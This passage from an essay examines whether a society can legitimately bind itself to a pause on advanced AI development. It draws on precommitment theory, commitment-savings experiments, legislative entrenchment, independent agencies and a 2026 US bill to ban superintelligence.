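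This kind of case matters for AI because a later majority that wants to lift a pause may be biased or badly informed but still has capacity in the clinical sense. No court could declare an electorate unfit to decide, and a government that claimed this power would have abandoned democracy. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has raised a related objection to treating constitutions as precommitments. Defenders of a pause therefore cannot use psychiatry's best justification for ignoring a refusal. They need a case in which binding fully competent people is acceptable, and banks provide one.

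### Three experiments with money

Strotz and Laibson predicted that some people would pay to restrict their own choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It had no other advantage over an ordinary account. Even so, 202 people, or 28%, opened one, and most chose a date rather than an amount. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were more likely to sign up. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group.

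Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a harsher contract. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and its byproduct cotinine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% accepted. Smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. The group offered the contract includes the 89% who declined. If the offer made no difference to them, it raised the success rate of those who accepted by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11).

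The smoking contract was also well designed. A laboratory test determined whether smokers had kept to it, so they could not talk their way out of it, and the bank gained nothing when they failed.

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered low-income savers in the Philippines an account with regular instalments and let them choose both the savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose a great deal, but 55% of those who opened the account defaulted and paid the penalty. Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the fieldwork, puts that penalty at one to two days' wages and reports similar failure rates in many other studies of commitment devices.

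John suspects that the penalties were too small. A small penalty can leave a saver worse off than no penalty. If skipping an instalment has the same benefit of 60 and later cost of 100 as the AI launch in the earlier example, skipping is worth 10 to the saver when the instalment is due, so a penalty of more than 10 will prevent it. A saver facing a penalty of 11 pays the instalment, while one facing a penalty of 9 skips it anyway and loses the 9 as well.

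People choose too small a penalty when they underestimate their own bias. If this saver expected to give later costs a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, skipping would seem to be worth only 60 − 55 = 5, and a penalty of 6 would look sufficient. That penalty is actually too small, so the saver defaults and ends up 6 worse off than with no contract. John's data fit this explanation. Savers who were more aware of their present bias were less likely to open the account, but when they did open it, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less.

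Legislators could make the same mistake with AI. A parliament that only half believes in the temptation to break a pause might set fines that look severe when the law passes but that a company would willingly pay once it was close to building a valuable system. The country would then spend money on enforcement without getting a pause.

In the two trials here that report uptake, 72% and 89% of people turned the contract down and remained free to spend or smoke as they liked. Some presumably had no problem with self-control, while others may have wanted to keep their options open. A national pause, by contrast, binds everyone, including the people who would have declined it.

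### Which conditions a society could meet

A locked savings account is fairly easy to accept because the customer asked for it, the lock ends on a known date and little is at stake. Compulsory treatment needs much more justification. The Dutch procedure and patients' experience suggest five conditions for holding someone to an earlier decision.

- The author was competent and under no pressure when making it.
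- The document names the trigger in terms that other people can check.
- Someone with no stake in the outcome decides whether the trigger has occurred.
- The author has been through such episodes before and knows what they do to their judgement.
- The author reviews the decision regularly while well and can withdraw it.

A society could meet the competence condition reasonably well. A legislature can hold hearings, spend a year on a bill and vote when there is no crisis, which is more preparation than most patients do before signing a directive.

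It could also name a trigger, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, but borderline cases would remain. One of the Dutch patients had written that a bit of excitement was still acceptable, then found it hard to say where ordinary excitement ended and mania began. Evaluators would face the same difficulty with a model that narrowly missed the threshold, and the developer would dispute their judgment.

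Finding a disinterested assessor is harder. A Dutch judge gains nothing from a patient's treatment, but everyone has some stake in whether advanced AI arrives, and many of the people best able to test AI models work for the companies that build them. Still, a society could exclude anyone with a financial stake in the outcome and give the decision to several bodies with different interests.

A law can easily require regular review of a pause, but such review is hard to justify on the psychiatric model. A patient reviews her directive between episodes, when a doctor can confirm that she is well. If AI's attractions grow steadily, there may be no such interval, and every review will take place under more temptation than the last. Yet the psychiatric model also lets a patient withdraw her directive while she has capacity. Since nobody can show that later voters have lost capacity, the model would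 let a majority of them end the pause, provided that they used a procedure as careful as the one that created it.

The British patients trusted their earlier judgement over their later one because they had seen both and had lived with the results. One Dutch patient said that she learned more each time she fell ill and could put more into her directive afterwards. A society deciding on AI has no such experience, because no society has yet had a superintelligence within reach and seen how its voters behave. It can study how people responded to nuclear power or cloning, but this is closer to a family history of illness than to a diagnosis. A family history is a good reason to watch for early signs, but no judge would order treatment based on it alone. Waiting for a first episode would supply the missing evidence, but if those who fear extinction are right, nobody would survive to use it.

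## Whether a people can bind itself as a person can

A patient who writes a directive and a saver who locks an account both give orders about their own future. When a country pauses AI, some citizens will have voted for the pause and others against it, and those later most tempted to end it may be a different group again. Spinoza avoided this difficulty by writing about kings, but even his example is odd. In the passage that *Ulysses Unbound* quotes, he takes his Persian kings from chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel, where officials who resent Daniel talk King Darius into a decree that forbids anyone, for thirty days, to pray to any god or person except the king. Daniel goes on praying. Darius spends the rest of the day trying to save him, but he cannot alter his own decree and has him thrown to the lions.

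Daniel survives by a miracle, but his story gives little support to permanent decrees. The king's order was foolish, his later wish to spare Daniel was wise, and he kept his word by putting Daniel, rather than himself, in the lions' den.

### Elster's theory and his retraction

Many people before Elster described a constitution as a restraint a people puts on itself. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, quotes several of them. The nineteenth-century US senator John Potter Stockton compared constitutions to chains that people put on while sane so they will not kill themselves in a frenzy, and the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote of Peter sober binding Peter drunk. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) was mainly about how individuals cope with a weak will. It discussed politics only briefly, suggesting that regular elections might be how voters protect themselves against their own impulsiveness.

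The same book set out the conditions an act must meet to count as self-binding. Rothwell lists five, and a pause on AI could fail any of them.

1. People act now in order to make a certain later decision more likely. If a shortage of chips happens to slow AI down, nobody has precommitted to anything.
2. The act takes some options away. A government that announces a pause while every company remains free to train new models has not bound itself.
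3. The act starts some process in the outside world. Resolving to be strong is not enough, because a weak will is the reason for precommitting in the first place.
4. Tying the knot now is easier than resisting without it would be later. A treaty gains nothing if signing it is as hard as refusing the technology would be.
5. The act is something people do, not something they leave undone. Elster's reason was that people who stay in a situation might never have chosen to enter it.

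By the last condition, voters who inherit a pause and never get round to repealing it have not bound themselves.

By 2000 Elster had largely given up the idea that constitutions are acts of self-binding. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the change to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had commented on his earlier book that people in politics only ever try to tie other people's hands. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his original view, and he pointed out that Ulysses constrained others too, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. He now wrote that obviously no electorate had ever used elections to guard against its own impulses.

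He had come to think it misleading to treat a group as a very large individual. When a person plans ahead, one part of the mind can claim to look after the whole. But society has "neither an ego nor an id", in a phrase Rothwell quotes, and no group within it has a built-in claim to speak for the general interest.

Elster also doubted that constitutions can bind at all. The rope held Ulysses whatever he came to want. A country's courts, police and parliament all consist of members of the same society, so if enough of them want a pause to end, there is no outsider to enforce it. Yet constitutions often hold in practice. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson has studied why, and Rothwell suggests that they constrain because people treat a breach as a grave act even when nothing physically prevents it. A constitutional ban on training new models could therefore make it harder for a government to resume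 training, though not impossible.

### Whose hands a pause would tie

Seip's remark makes it harder to call an AI pause self-restraint. Hardly any of the people who would vote for a pause train advanced models. The law would stop a small number of companies and their staff from doing that work, while most voters could keep working as before.

A pause would still restrain the voters in some ways, since they too would go without cures and cheaper services that they may later want badly. A legislature that makes the pause hard to repeal also limits its own options after the next election. The claim that "we" are tying our own hands is therefore partly true, and how true depends on what the pause's supporters stand to lose. A country with no advanced AI industry gives up little by proposing a worldwide halt. A company that backs a limit on new training just after it has trained the world's strongest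 model mostly restricts its rivals.

Rothwell thinks the binding-others objection rests on a mistake that critics and defenders of constitutional precommitment share. Both assume that a person must choose her commitments, whereas people plainly have some they never chose. Rothwell accepts that constitutional precommitment is undemocratic, and thinks this is the purpose of a constitution. She may well be right about the word "commitment", but defenders of a pause wanted to use the Ulysses story to tell people who demand release that the restriction is their own decision, and her argument doesn't support that reply. If people can have commitments they didn't choose, a citizen can agree that the pause is one and still ask why other people were entitled to impose it. Rothwell grants that choice may matter to whether a government is good, which is the question dissenters are asking.

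### Rules that enable and rules that forbid

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, begins with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. He asks why a nation that bases its laws on consent should organise its politics around an old agreement deliberately made hard to change. He answers that constitutional rules are not mainly restraints. János Kis reconstructs the reasoning in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). Individuals cannot decide anything as a group until they have a procedure for deciding. If the procedure is open to challenge at every vote, the losers can always demand a different one, and nothing stays settled. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore let later generations settle questions that they otherwise could not.

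Holmes compares constitutional rules to grammar, which restricts how people order their words but also lets others understand them. Even perfectly rational citizens with no weakness of will would need a fixed way of reaching decisions, so his argument doesn't depend on the kind of temptation Ulysses faced.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher and the best-known critic of constitutional precommitment, replies that this is a different subject, which Kis reports he calls "procedural pre-decision". Ulysses wanted to rule out one act, swimming to the island, whereas a community that adopts majority voting rules out no result in advance, because whatever the majority chooses will be valid. So even if Holmes is right, he has justified fixing the procedure for deciding about AI but not the decision itself.

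The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules that impose duties, like the law against theft, from rules that confer powers, like the law of wills, without which nobody could make a legally valid will. Langton (2026) applies this distinction to speech in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*. An AI pause is the first kind of rule, because it forbids something. If a legislature repealed it tomorrow, citizens could vote, sue and pass laws just as before. By this test, a pause is an ordinary policy, however much may depend on it.

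Supporters of a pause could object that a superintelligence outside human control would end self-government, so a pause protects every later decision. This claim could fit a category in González-Ricoy's *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (2013). He places the preconditions for a properly working democracy between political rights, such as free elections, and non-political ones, such as environmental rights. Public schooling and freedom from starvation are often counted among these preconditions. He warns that the limits of this group depend on how one defines democracy, and in the case of AI it could be extended to include opposite policies. People who fear extinction will count a pause as a precondition, while those who fear conquest by a rival state with better AI will count building AI as one. Neither view is absurd, but each rests on a forecast that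 other citizens dispute, and a disputed forecast cannot justify removing a policy from ordinary politics.

Some other rules about AI do enable self-government in Holmes's sense. Examples would be rules that only humans may vote or sit in parliament, that officials must count votes in a way people can check, and that elected governments must keep the ability to switch off any system they rely on. Repealing these rules would leave later voters less able to make decisions, whatever they wanted to decide. The procedure for lifting a pause could also qualify, if it sets who votes and what hearings must come first without favouring either result.

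González-Ricoy adds that different kinds of rules are democratic for different reasons. An electoral law is democratic because of its content, wherever it came from, and he cites the electoral law of post-war Japan. Conversely, Waldron had argued that if the people voted to experiment with dictatorship, there might be a democratic reason to let them, but the vote would not make dictatorship democratic. In González-Ricoy's view, environmental or privacy rights are democratic mainly because of how people adopted them. A pause is much more like an environmental right than an electoral law, so it can be no more democratic than the process that produced it.

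His account of that process, taken from the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, requires long public discussion, deep engagement by citizens and wide agreement at the end. A poll falls well short of this. In 1986, 71% of British people told pollsters that a bill of rights would improve their democracy, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin treated the figure only as a sign of what they might support after an intense public debate. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence should be read with the same caution.

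### Waldron's two arguments

Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) opposes letting judges strike down laws under an entrenched bill of rights. As the review essay *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002) explains, Waldron thinks that people who take rights seriously should respect their fellow citizens as thinking agents, and should therefore let them settle their disagreements by voting. He answers the fear of mass panic by arguing that panics are short, so a compulsory delay would deal with them and leave the majority in charge.

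That leaves lasting restrictions, against which he has two main arguments. Kis calls the first one the objection from disagreement.

1. Ulysses thinks clearly before the voyage and cannot think clearly while he hears the song.
2. This difference is the reason for treating the earlier order as his real decision and the later one as the work of the spell.
3. A political community contains many people who disagree in good faith, both before it adopts a constitution and afterwards.
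4. When a later majority rejects what an earlier one accepted, the balance of opinion has shifted among people who were reasoning all along.
5. Nothing marks the earlier majority's view as what the community really thinks, so enforcing it against the later majority just lets one side of a continuing dispute win.

The other is the objection from independent judgment.

1. Ulysses stays in control because he gives his crew an exact order, not to untie him until the island is behind them.
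2. The crew have nothing to decide, and act almost as if they were his own limbs.
3. Constitutional principles are general, and a phrase such as "equal protection" does not tell a judge how to rule in a hard case.
4. Judges must therefore interpret the principles and rely on their own judgment.
5. A people that gives judges the rope has also given them the decision.

The objection from disagreement is strongest when applied to AI. Experts were already divided when campaigners first proposed to bind anyone, with some warning of extinction and others, such as Yann LeCun, dismissing the worry. Suppose that a pause passes narrowly in 2027 and a narrow majority wants to lift it in 2035. Present bias might explain the change, but so might a few people moving from one existing camp to the other. The opponents of 2027 make it especially hard to attribute the change to temptation, because they held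 their view years before any benefit was within reach and were thinking as clearly as the people who outvoted them. Other people can later come to oppose the pause for the same considered reasons.

One of Waldron's distinctions helps the other side a little. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* reports that he contrasts moral disputes, in which each side has its own idea of what counts as a justification, with mainstream science, in which opponents largely share a method. Part of the dispute about AI is scientific. Two researchers who disagree about whether a model will try to avoid being switched off can design an experiment and both accept the result. People who tie a pause to such a finding are not simply entrenching one camp's opinion.

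People disagree about how large a risk of disaster they should accept for the sake of curing cancer, and this is a moral disagreement that no experiment can settle. Researchers also disagree about what could count as evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened, which is closer to the situation Waldron finds among moralists than to ordinary science.

The objection from independent judgment applies only to some kinds of pause. A six-month halt or a ban on training runs above a stated amount of computing power needs no interpretation, so the officials who enforce it are very like Ulysses's crew. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence requires much more interpretation, because its prohibition ends only with broad scientific agreement and strong public support. Somebody will have to decide which scientists count and how broad the agreement must be, and that person would hold great power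 because the question is so important.

Ulysses could give an exact order because the island stayed where Circe had said it was, but exact rules for AI can go out of date quickly. Developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a limit that stops dangerous models in one year may fail to stop them a few years later. An official who isn't allowed to use judgment cannot correct the limit.

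### Better procedures in place of a clearer head

Kis accepts both of Waldron's contrasts with the Ulysses story but denies that they settle the matter. He treats the story as an instance of a general pattern. Someone who has trouble making good decisions authorises another party to bind and release them so that they act on their better decisions, and keeps some control over that party. Ulysses's better decisions are those he makes with a clear head, and he keeps control by giving an exact order. Kis thinks a community can have a different standard for better decisions and a different means of control.

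A people can have a better decision procedure instead of a clearer head. People who will never agree on which decisions are correct may still agree that one procedure gets them right more often than another. Kis's main example is a parliament compared with a referendum.

The case for the referendum rests on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose a question has a right answer and each voter is independently more likely than not to find it. The larger the group, the closer a majority vote comes to being certainly right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 people about 98%. But if each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. With voters who are right 45% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right only about 16% of the time.

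Kis argues that a voter's accuracy depends on the size of the electorate. Learning about a complicated question takes time, and it makes a difference only if the extra knowledge improves one's vote and that vote decides the result. Among millions of voters, one vote will almost certainly not decide the result, so it is rational to remain fairly ignorant. Voters' errors need not cancel out, either. Taxpayers who don't see everything they pay, for example, tend to think that public services are cheaper than they are, and so ask for too many of them. Members of a parliament, by contrast, are paid to study public questions, have staff and expert advice, and are more likely to cast a deciding vote.

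This fits a referendum on lifting an AI pause rather well. Advertisements would show voters the benefits, while the evidence on whether developers can control their models would take weeks to read. Voters could make a systematic mistake without being greedy, panicked or under a spell. They could also err in the opposite direction if most of them knew nothing about AI except one frightening accident. This is a reason to send the decision through hearings and an informed assembly, and it holds even though experts disagree.

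Waldron answers that people disagree about procedures as well. Some trust those with most at stake in the outcome, others trust scholars, and others think that scholarship gets in the way. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, argues that if a reasonable objection is enough to deprive a rule of authority, and people can reasonably object to every rule, then no rule has authority, including majority rule. Waldron therefore has to allow that some objections to majority rule don't count. Estlund also asks why nobody would settle laws by tossing a coin, which treats everyone equally. The natural explanation is that people expect voting and debate to produce better decisions, and once they judge majority rule partly by its results, they may judge a parliament or a court in the same way.

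This part of Kis's reply succeeds, but it helps the case for a pause less than supporters might hope. If an informed assembly is the best judge of whether to lift a pause, it is also the best judge of whether to adopt one, and its vote to lift a pause deserves as much respect as its vote to adopt one.

Requiring a two-thirds majority to lift a pause makes a country less likely to end the pause too early but more likely to keep it too long. The rule is worthwhile only if the first mistake is much worse than the second, and the two camps disagree about whether it is.

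### Officials whom the people can still overrule

Kis proposes control after the event in place of exact orders. Voters already accept this with members of parliament. Someone may vote for a party because it promises a policy, and the party may honestly change its mind after the election. The voters cannot command it to keep the promise, but they can remove it at the next election, and Kis thinks this is enough for them to count as governing themselves.

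Judges do not face elections, so he relies on the legislature's power to overrule them by amending the constitution as a check. He thinks amendment should be hard, but still possible for a broad and lasting coalition with strong public support. In the meantime, the legislature can pass a revised version of the law that the judges struck down and make them consider it again.

He wants such judges because even a well-meaning party may defer to a popular belief it knows is mistaken, since losing the election would hand power to a rival that it honestly thinks would do more harm. Judges who don't have to win elections are free of this pressure. Similarly, legislators who have read the evidence on AI safety might vote to lift a pause because their voters are impatient.

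Kis, however, applies the argument to individual rights, and says that occasional policy mistakes need not be of moral concern unless the total loss is very great. This counts against leaving most AI regulation to independent officials. If a regulator or a parliament misjudges the rules for chatbots in schools, voters can correct the mistake later. Kis's exception applies to a system that might escape human control, and there is a real case for having it regulated by officials who do not fear the next election. Those officials would need closer supervision than Kis's judges do. Judges act only when somebody brings a case, and only on existing laws, whereas a safety agency might decide every year whether a whole industry may keep operating.

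Kis's closing remarks on human rights treaties also bear on Elster's worry that there is nobody outside a society to hold it to its commitments. Countries that join such a treaty bind themselves jointly and supervise one another. This gives each country outside supervision, which its own courts cannot provide.

Wil Waluchow, a Canadian philosopher of law, defends the Ulysses comparison more directly. *Constitutions as Living Trees: An Idiot Defends* (Waluchow, 2005) takes its subtitle from Waldron's remark that anyone who thinks constitutional precommitment is like Ulysses's is an idiot. Waluchow finds considerable truth in the metaphor despite deep disagreement about what rights require. On his account, people who adopt a charter of rights commit themselves to having their decisions reviewed, not to answers fixed by the founders. The charter grows like a tree as courts work out its meaning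 case by case. Waldron saw entrenchment as a mixture of self-assurance and mistrust of others, but Waluchow sees humility in it, since responsible people can recognise the limits of their own judgment and welcome a check by others less affected by those limits.

The check can be weaker than a veto. Waluchow points to Canada, where a legislature may openly override certain rights for renewable periods of up to five years, and to New Zealand, where courts assess laws against the bill of rights but cannot strike them down. An AI safety body could similarly publish a finding that lifting a pause was dangerous, and the legislature could lift the pause only by openly overriding the finding and voting at intervals to renew the override.

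A living rule, whose interpretation can change over time, is probably the most attractive version of the Ulysses argument for a technology that changes quickly, but it gives a pause little permanence. The voters who adopt a pause have limited judgment too, so humility is as much a reason to let others review the pause as to keep it. A living rule also leaves more decisions to the people who interpret it, which was Waldron's complaint.

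Waluchow tries to limit judges' freedom by distinguishing a community's moral opinions, which may be hasty, from its deeper moral commitments. Natalie Stoljar objects that the distinction either cannot do what he needs or requires judges to make their own value judgments about which views are authentic. The second option undermines his claim that self-government is purely a matter of procedure. Campaigners on AI face the same dilemma. If they say the public is truly committed to safety even though it has just voted to lift the pause, they need evidence of that commitment other than their own belief that safety is right.

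Together these replies give good support to compulsory delays and hearings, and to a safety agency that a broad and lasting majority can overrule. They give weaker support to a two-thirds rule, which also depends on the claim that lifting a pause too early would be far worse than lifting it too late. Neither writer supports a ban that no majority could ever lift, because Kis requires some way of overruling those who enforce it and Waluchow rejects fixed precommitments altogether.

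### The people who voted against it

The argument so far concerns people who change their minds, or at least could. But some citizens will have opposed the pause from the beginning. Like Ulysses's rowers with wax in their ears, they follow an arrangement that somebody else made. They neither foresaw their own weakness nor asked for help, so the pause can't be justified to them on those grounds.

For people who never consented to a pause, the ordinary case for majority rule applies instead of the Ulysses argument. In *The Circumstances of Politics*, Latham-Gambi sets out Waldron's starting point, that people feel the need for a common course of action even though they disagree about what it should be. The need is unusually strong with AI. If one company builds a system that nobody can control, it endangers people who wanted no part of it, so the two sides can't each live by their own view.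 Without a pause, people who fear the technology face a risk they never consented to. Latham-Gambi warns against looking only at disagreement, because a shared political life is fragile and needs upkeep. A majority that ignored its opponents' objections to a pause would erode the loyalty that leads them to obey it.

Dworkin thought that a member of a political community shares in its acts even after voting against them, as a player shares in the team's defeat. Waldron objected that this strains the ideas of self and autonomy that precommitment depends on. A researcher whose project the law has shut down may accept that "we" did it and still deny that she restrained herself. On Kis's more modest view, she has evidence that the others acted in good faith if the procedure treated her as an equal and was at least as likely as any available alternative to reach a correct decision. If they chose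 an inferior procedure because it favoured their side, she has reason to disown the result.

The researcher may also ask whether the state may force her to stop if it cannot justify the law to her. Waldron, replying to Estlund, suggested that it sometimes may, even if she then has no duty to obey. Estlund answered that a principle against having bosses should protect people from unjustified force as much as from unjustified commands. He did not think every objector has a veto, since some objections are unreasonable. But if he is right, the government owes the researcher a reason she could accept, and the danger to other people is a much better candidate than a promise she never made.

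Entrenchment worsens the position of people who opposed the pause from the start. In a fixed group of 100 voters, 60 might adopt a pause that the other 40 oppose, with a rule that 67 votes are needed to lift it. If 26 of the original supporters later change their minds, 66 people want the pause to end, but it continues. The argument from Ulysses applies at most to the 26, who once chose the restriction. The other 40, who make up most of the new majority, have opposed it throughout.

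A higher threshold for adoption would reduce the problem. If the pause had needed 67 votes, at most 33 people would have opposed it at the start, and at least 33 supporters would have to change sides before 66 people wanted release. Even then, up to half of those demanding release would never have asked to be bound.

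## What can hold a pause in place: laws, treaties and chips

People who never agreed to a pause and companies that expect to profit from its end will look for ways to end it. How long it lasts depends on who can undo it and how hard that would be for them. Promises are the easiest to undo, followed by statutes. AI companies have published voluntary safety pledges since 2023, and each can withdraw its own by publishing a new version.

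### What "permanent" means in a statute

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. When Sanders announced the plan three weeks earlier, Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). According to Stan (*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026), the published text forbids anyone to build or deploy superintelligence, which it defines as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

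A separate pause would cover every system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, about half the number that outside researchers estimate were used to train GPT-4. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

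*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban would be permanent and that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. In a statute, "permanent" means only that the law has no expiry date. A later Congress could repeal the ban the same way this one would have passed it, with a majority in each house and the president's signature. In practice repeal is somewhat harder, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators and a president who supports the ban can veto its repeal. But these hurdles protect every federal law, and a simple majority of senators can abolish the 60-vote rule, as it did for most appointments in 2013.

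A permanent ban still has an advantage over a one-year ban, which lapses if legislators can't assemble a majority for anything. Sanders had relied on the same inertia in March 2026 with *S. 4214*, a U.S. Senate bill that would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. Congress could end the moratorium by passing a law even without this condition, so the condition is mostly guidance to later legislators on what that law should achieve.

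Opponents of the September bill might be able to end the pause without repealing it. A president who disliked the pause could quickly staff the department with sympathetic people and have them issue lenient rules, which would end the pause under the bill's own terms. A supportive president could instead prolong it by leaving a few posts empty. The ban on superintelligence would remain after the pause ended, but enforcing it would require prosecutors to decide that a system beat humans at "most" tasks, and they could decline to do so.

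### Laws that try to protect themselves

A legislature that worries about repeal can write a higher threshold into the law. Britain tried this with election dates. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set an election every five years. It allowed an earlier one only if two thirds of all MPs, 434 out of 650, voted for it, or if the government lost a no-confidence vote and no new government won the confidence of MPs within 14 days. Theresa May got her two thirds easily in 2017. In the autumn of 2019, Boris Johnson asked for an election three times and never got more than 299 votes.

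The day after his third failure, Johnson's government introduced a short bill to hold an election on 12 December regardless of the 2011 Act. A bill needs only a simple majority, and this one passed the Commons that evening by 438 votes to 20. Labour had come to support an election by then, so the bill got four more votes than the two-thirds rule required. That rule had delayed Johnson by several weeks. It also exposed him to some risk, since MPs can amend a bill and his opponents might have changed this one to give 16-year-olds the vote. Parliament repealed the Act in 2022.

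British lawyers were not very surprised, because each Parliament can change any law that an earlier one made. But something similar happened in the United States. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a board to propose cuts in Medicare spending. The act allowed Congress to abolish the board only by a resolution introduced in January 2017 and passed by three fifths of the members of each house by that August. Congress missed the deadline, but abolished the board in February 2018 as part of a budget law that passed the House with 240 votes, fewer than three fifths of its members.

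Whether American law should allow such clauses is disputed. The traditional view is that one legislature cannot bind the next. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued against it in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They found no good basis for the rule in the Constitution's text or structure, and noted that legislatures routinely bind their successors anyway. A Congress that borrows money, signs a contract or builds a dam limits the next one's choices, often far more than a two-thirds clause would. They thought legislatures should have entrenchment as a tool, useful when a policy works only if people can count on it.

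John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that the rule against entrenchment is old and well supported, and that a majority about to lose office could use entrenchment to keep governing after voters had removed it. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took a middle position that suits an AI pause better than either. They objected to rules that are harder to repeal than to pass. If 51 legislators out of 100 adopt a rule that only 67 can repeal, they give themselves a power that they deny to the next 51. A rule that needed 67 votes to pass may fairly need 67 to repeal. On this view, a pause that could not win the larger vote at the start would have no claim to extra protection against repeal.

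Posner and Vermeule's point about contracts suggests a way to make repeal expensive without forbidding it. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting rules, and in 1989 Congress abolished those rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court left the new law standing but made the government pay damages. A government could likewise sign long contracts that turn data centers over to safety research, with heavy penalties for cancelling. A later majority could still end the pause, but the government would have to pay those penalties.

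### Independent agencies and constitutional amendments

Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules over discretion had its greatest influence on central banks. A government that controls interest rates is tempted to cut them before an election and let prices rise afterwards. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and letting that person set policy independently. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, apparently without lower growth or employment.

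Politicians can still undo this arrangement. The Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", but an order lapses unless both houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days. Having to override the bank in public is a fairly strong deterrent. The deterrent is weaker elsewhere. President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after a large rise in interest rates. Turkey's official inflation rate passed 85% in October 2022.

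Unlike a fixed law, an AI agency could keep the rules up to date. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) favour limits on the computing power used in training, and would have an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less computing power than before. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change such thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. An agency with this power could also raise the limit. A legislature could prevent this by letting the agency only lower the limit and keeping the power to raise it for itself.

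Central banks are an encouraging precedent, though not a close one. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so everyone can see whether the bank is doing its job. A bank that has raised rates too far can also cut them. An agency that enforces a pause has no similar measure of whether it is succeeding. If nothing terrible happens, supporters will credit the pause and critics will conclude that there was never any danger. The agency in the Sanders bill also looks less independent than a central bank. Senator Sanders's office says it would have an advisory board of AI experts, but the president can normally fire the head of a federal department at will.

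A constitutional amendment is much harder to remove. Three quarters of American states must ratify a repeal, so thirteen can block one, and the thirteen smallest contain less than 5% of the population. The country has ratified 27 amendments and repealed one, Prohibition. An amendment at least meets McGinnis and Rappaport's test, because the same large majorities must agree to adopt it and to remove it. But an amendment is just as hard to update, which is a problem for a threshold such as 10²⁵ operations, because better algorithms change what that much computation can do. Germany's constitution has a numerical limit in its debt brake, but that limit is a ratio of borrowing to national income, which doesn't become outdated in the same way.

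### Why the powerful obey at all

Daryl Levinson opens *Parchment and Politics* (2011) with Ulysses and asks what serves as the ropes when a political community binds itself. He wonders why a president backed by both the army and the public would respect constitutional limits on a war that he and most of the country think vital. The usual answer is that institutions stop him, because courts enforce the constitution and the separation of powers slows change. Levinson objects that this doesn't explain why a majority that can override a policy cannot also override the court that protects it.

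Suppose that in 2035 a popular president orders government laboratories to resume AI training because a rival seems close to a breakthrough. A judge rules the order unconstitutional but has no soldiers to enforce the ruling against a president who commands more than a million.

One answer from political science is that a written limit helps officials coordinate. An official who refuses an unlawful order alone will lose her job, and the next person will carry it out. If most officials refuse, the order fails and few of them suffer. Each therefore wants to know what the others will do, and a limit that everybody recognises helps them guess. This is a reason to prefer crude rules to clever ones. Thousands of engineers and civil servants could all see that a training run of 10²⁶ operations breaks a limit of 10²⁵, but they could argue for months over whether a model was "unsafe" while the run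 finished. Crude rules also go out of date, however, so a pause that is easy to defend may not stay useful for long.

Rulers may also obey because they expect to be out of power one day. A party that ignores the courts while in office teaches its opponents to do the same. This reason for restraint is unusually fragile with AI, because a government might believe that the forbidden system would keep it in power permanently.

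### Who would gain from keeping a pause

People also defend rules they benefit from. Franklin Roosevelt reportedly said he had workers pay into Social Security so that no politician could ever scrap it. Two well-known works on climate policy turn this observation into a method. Richard Lazarus, in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change* (2009), expected opponents to wear down any climate law after it passed, so he wanted Congress to include features that would make the law hard to weaken and easy to strengthen. Kelly Levin and colleagues, in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012), blamed inaction partly on an irrational habit of discounting the future, which is close to present bias. They wanted policymakers to ask what makes a measure hard to reverse from the start, what deepens support for it over time, and what brings in new supporters.

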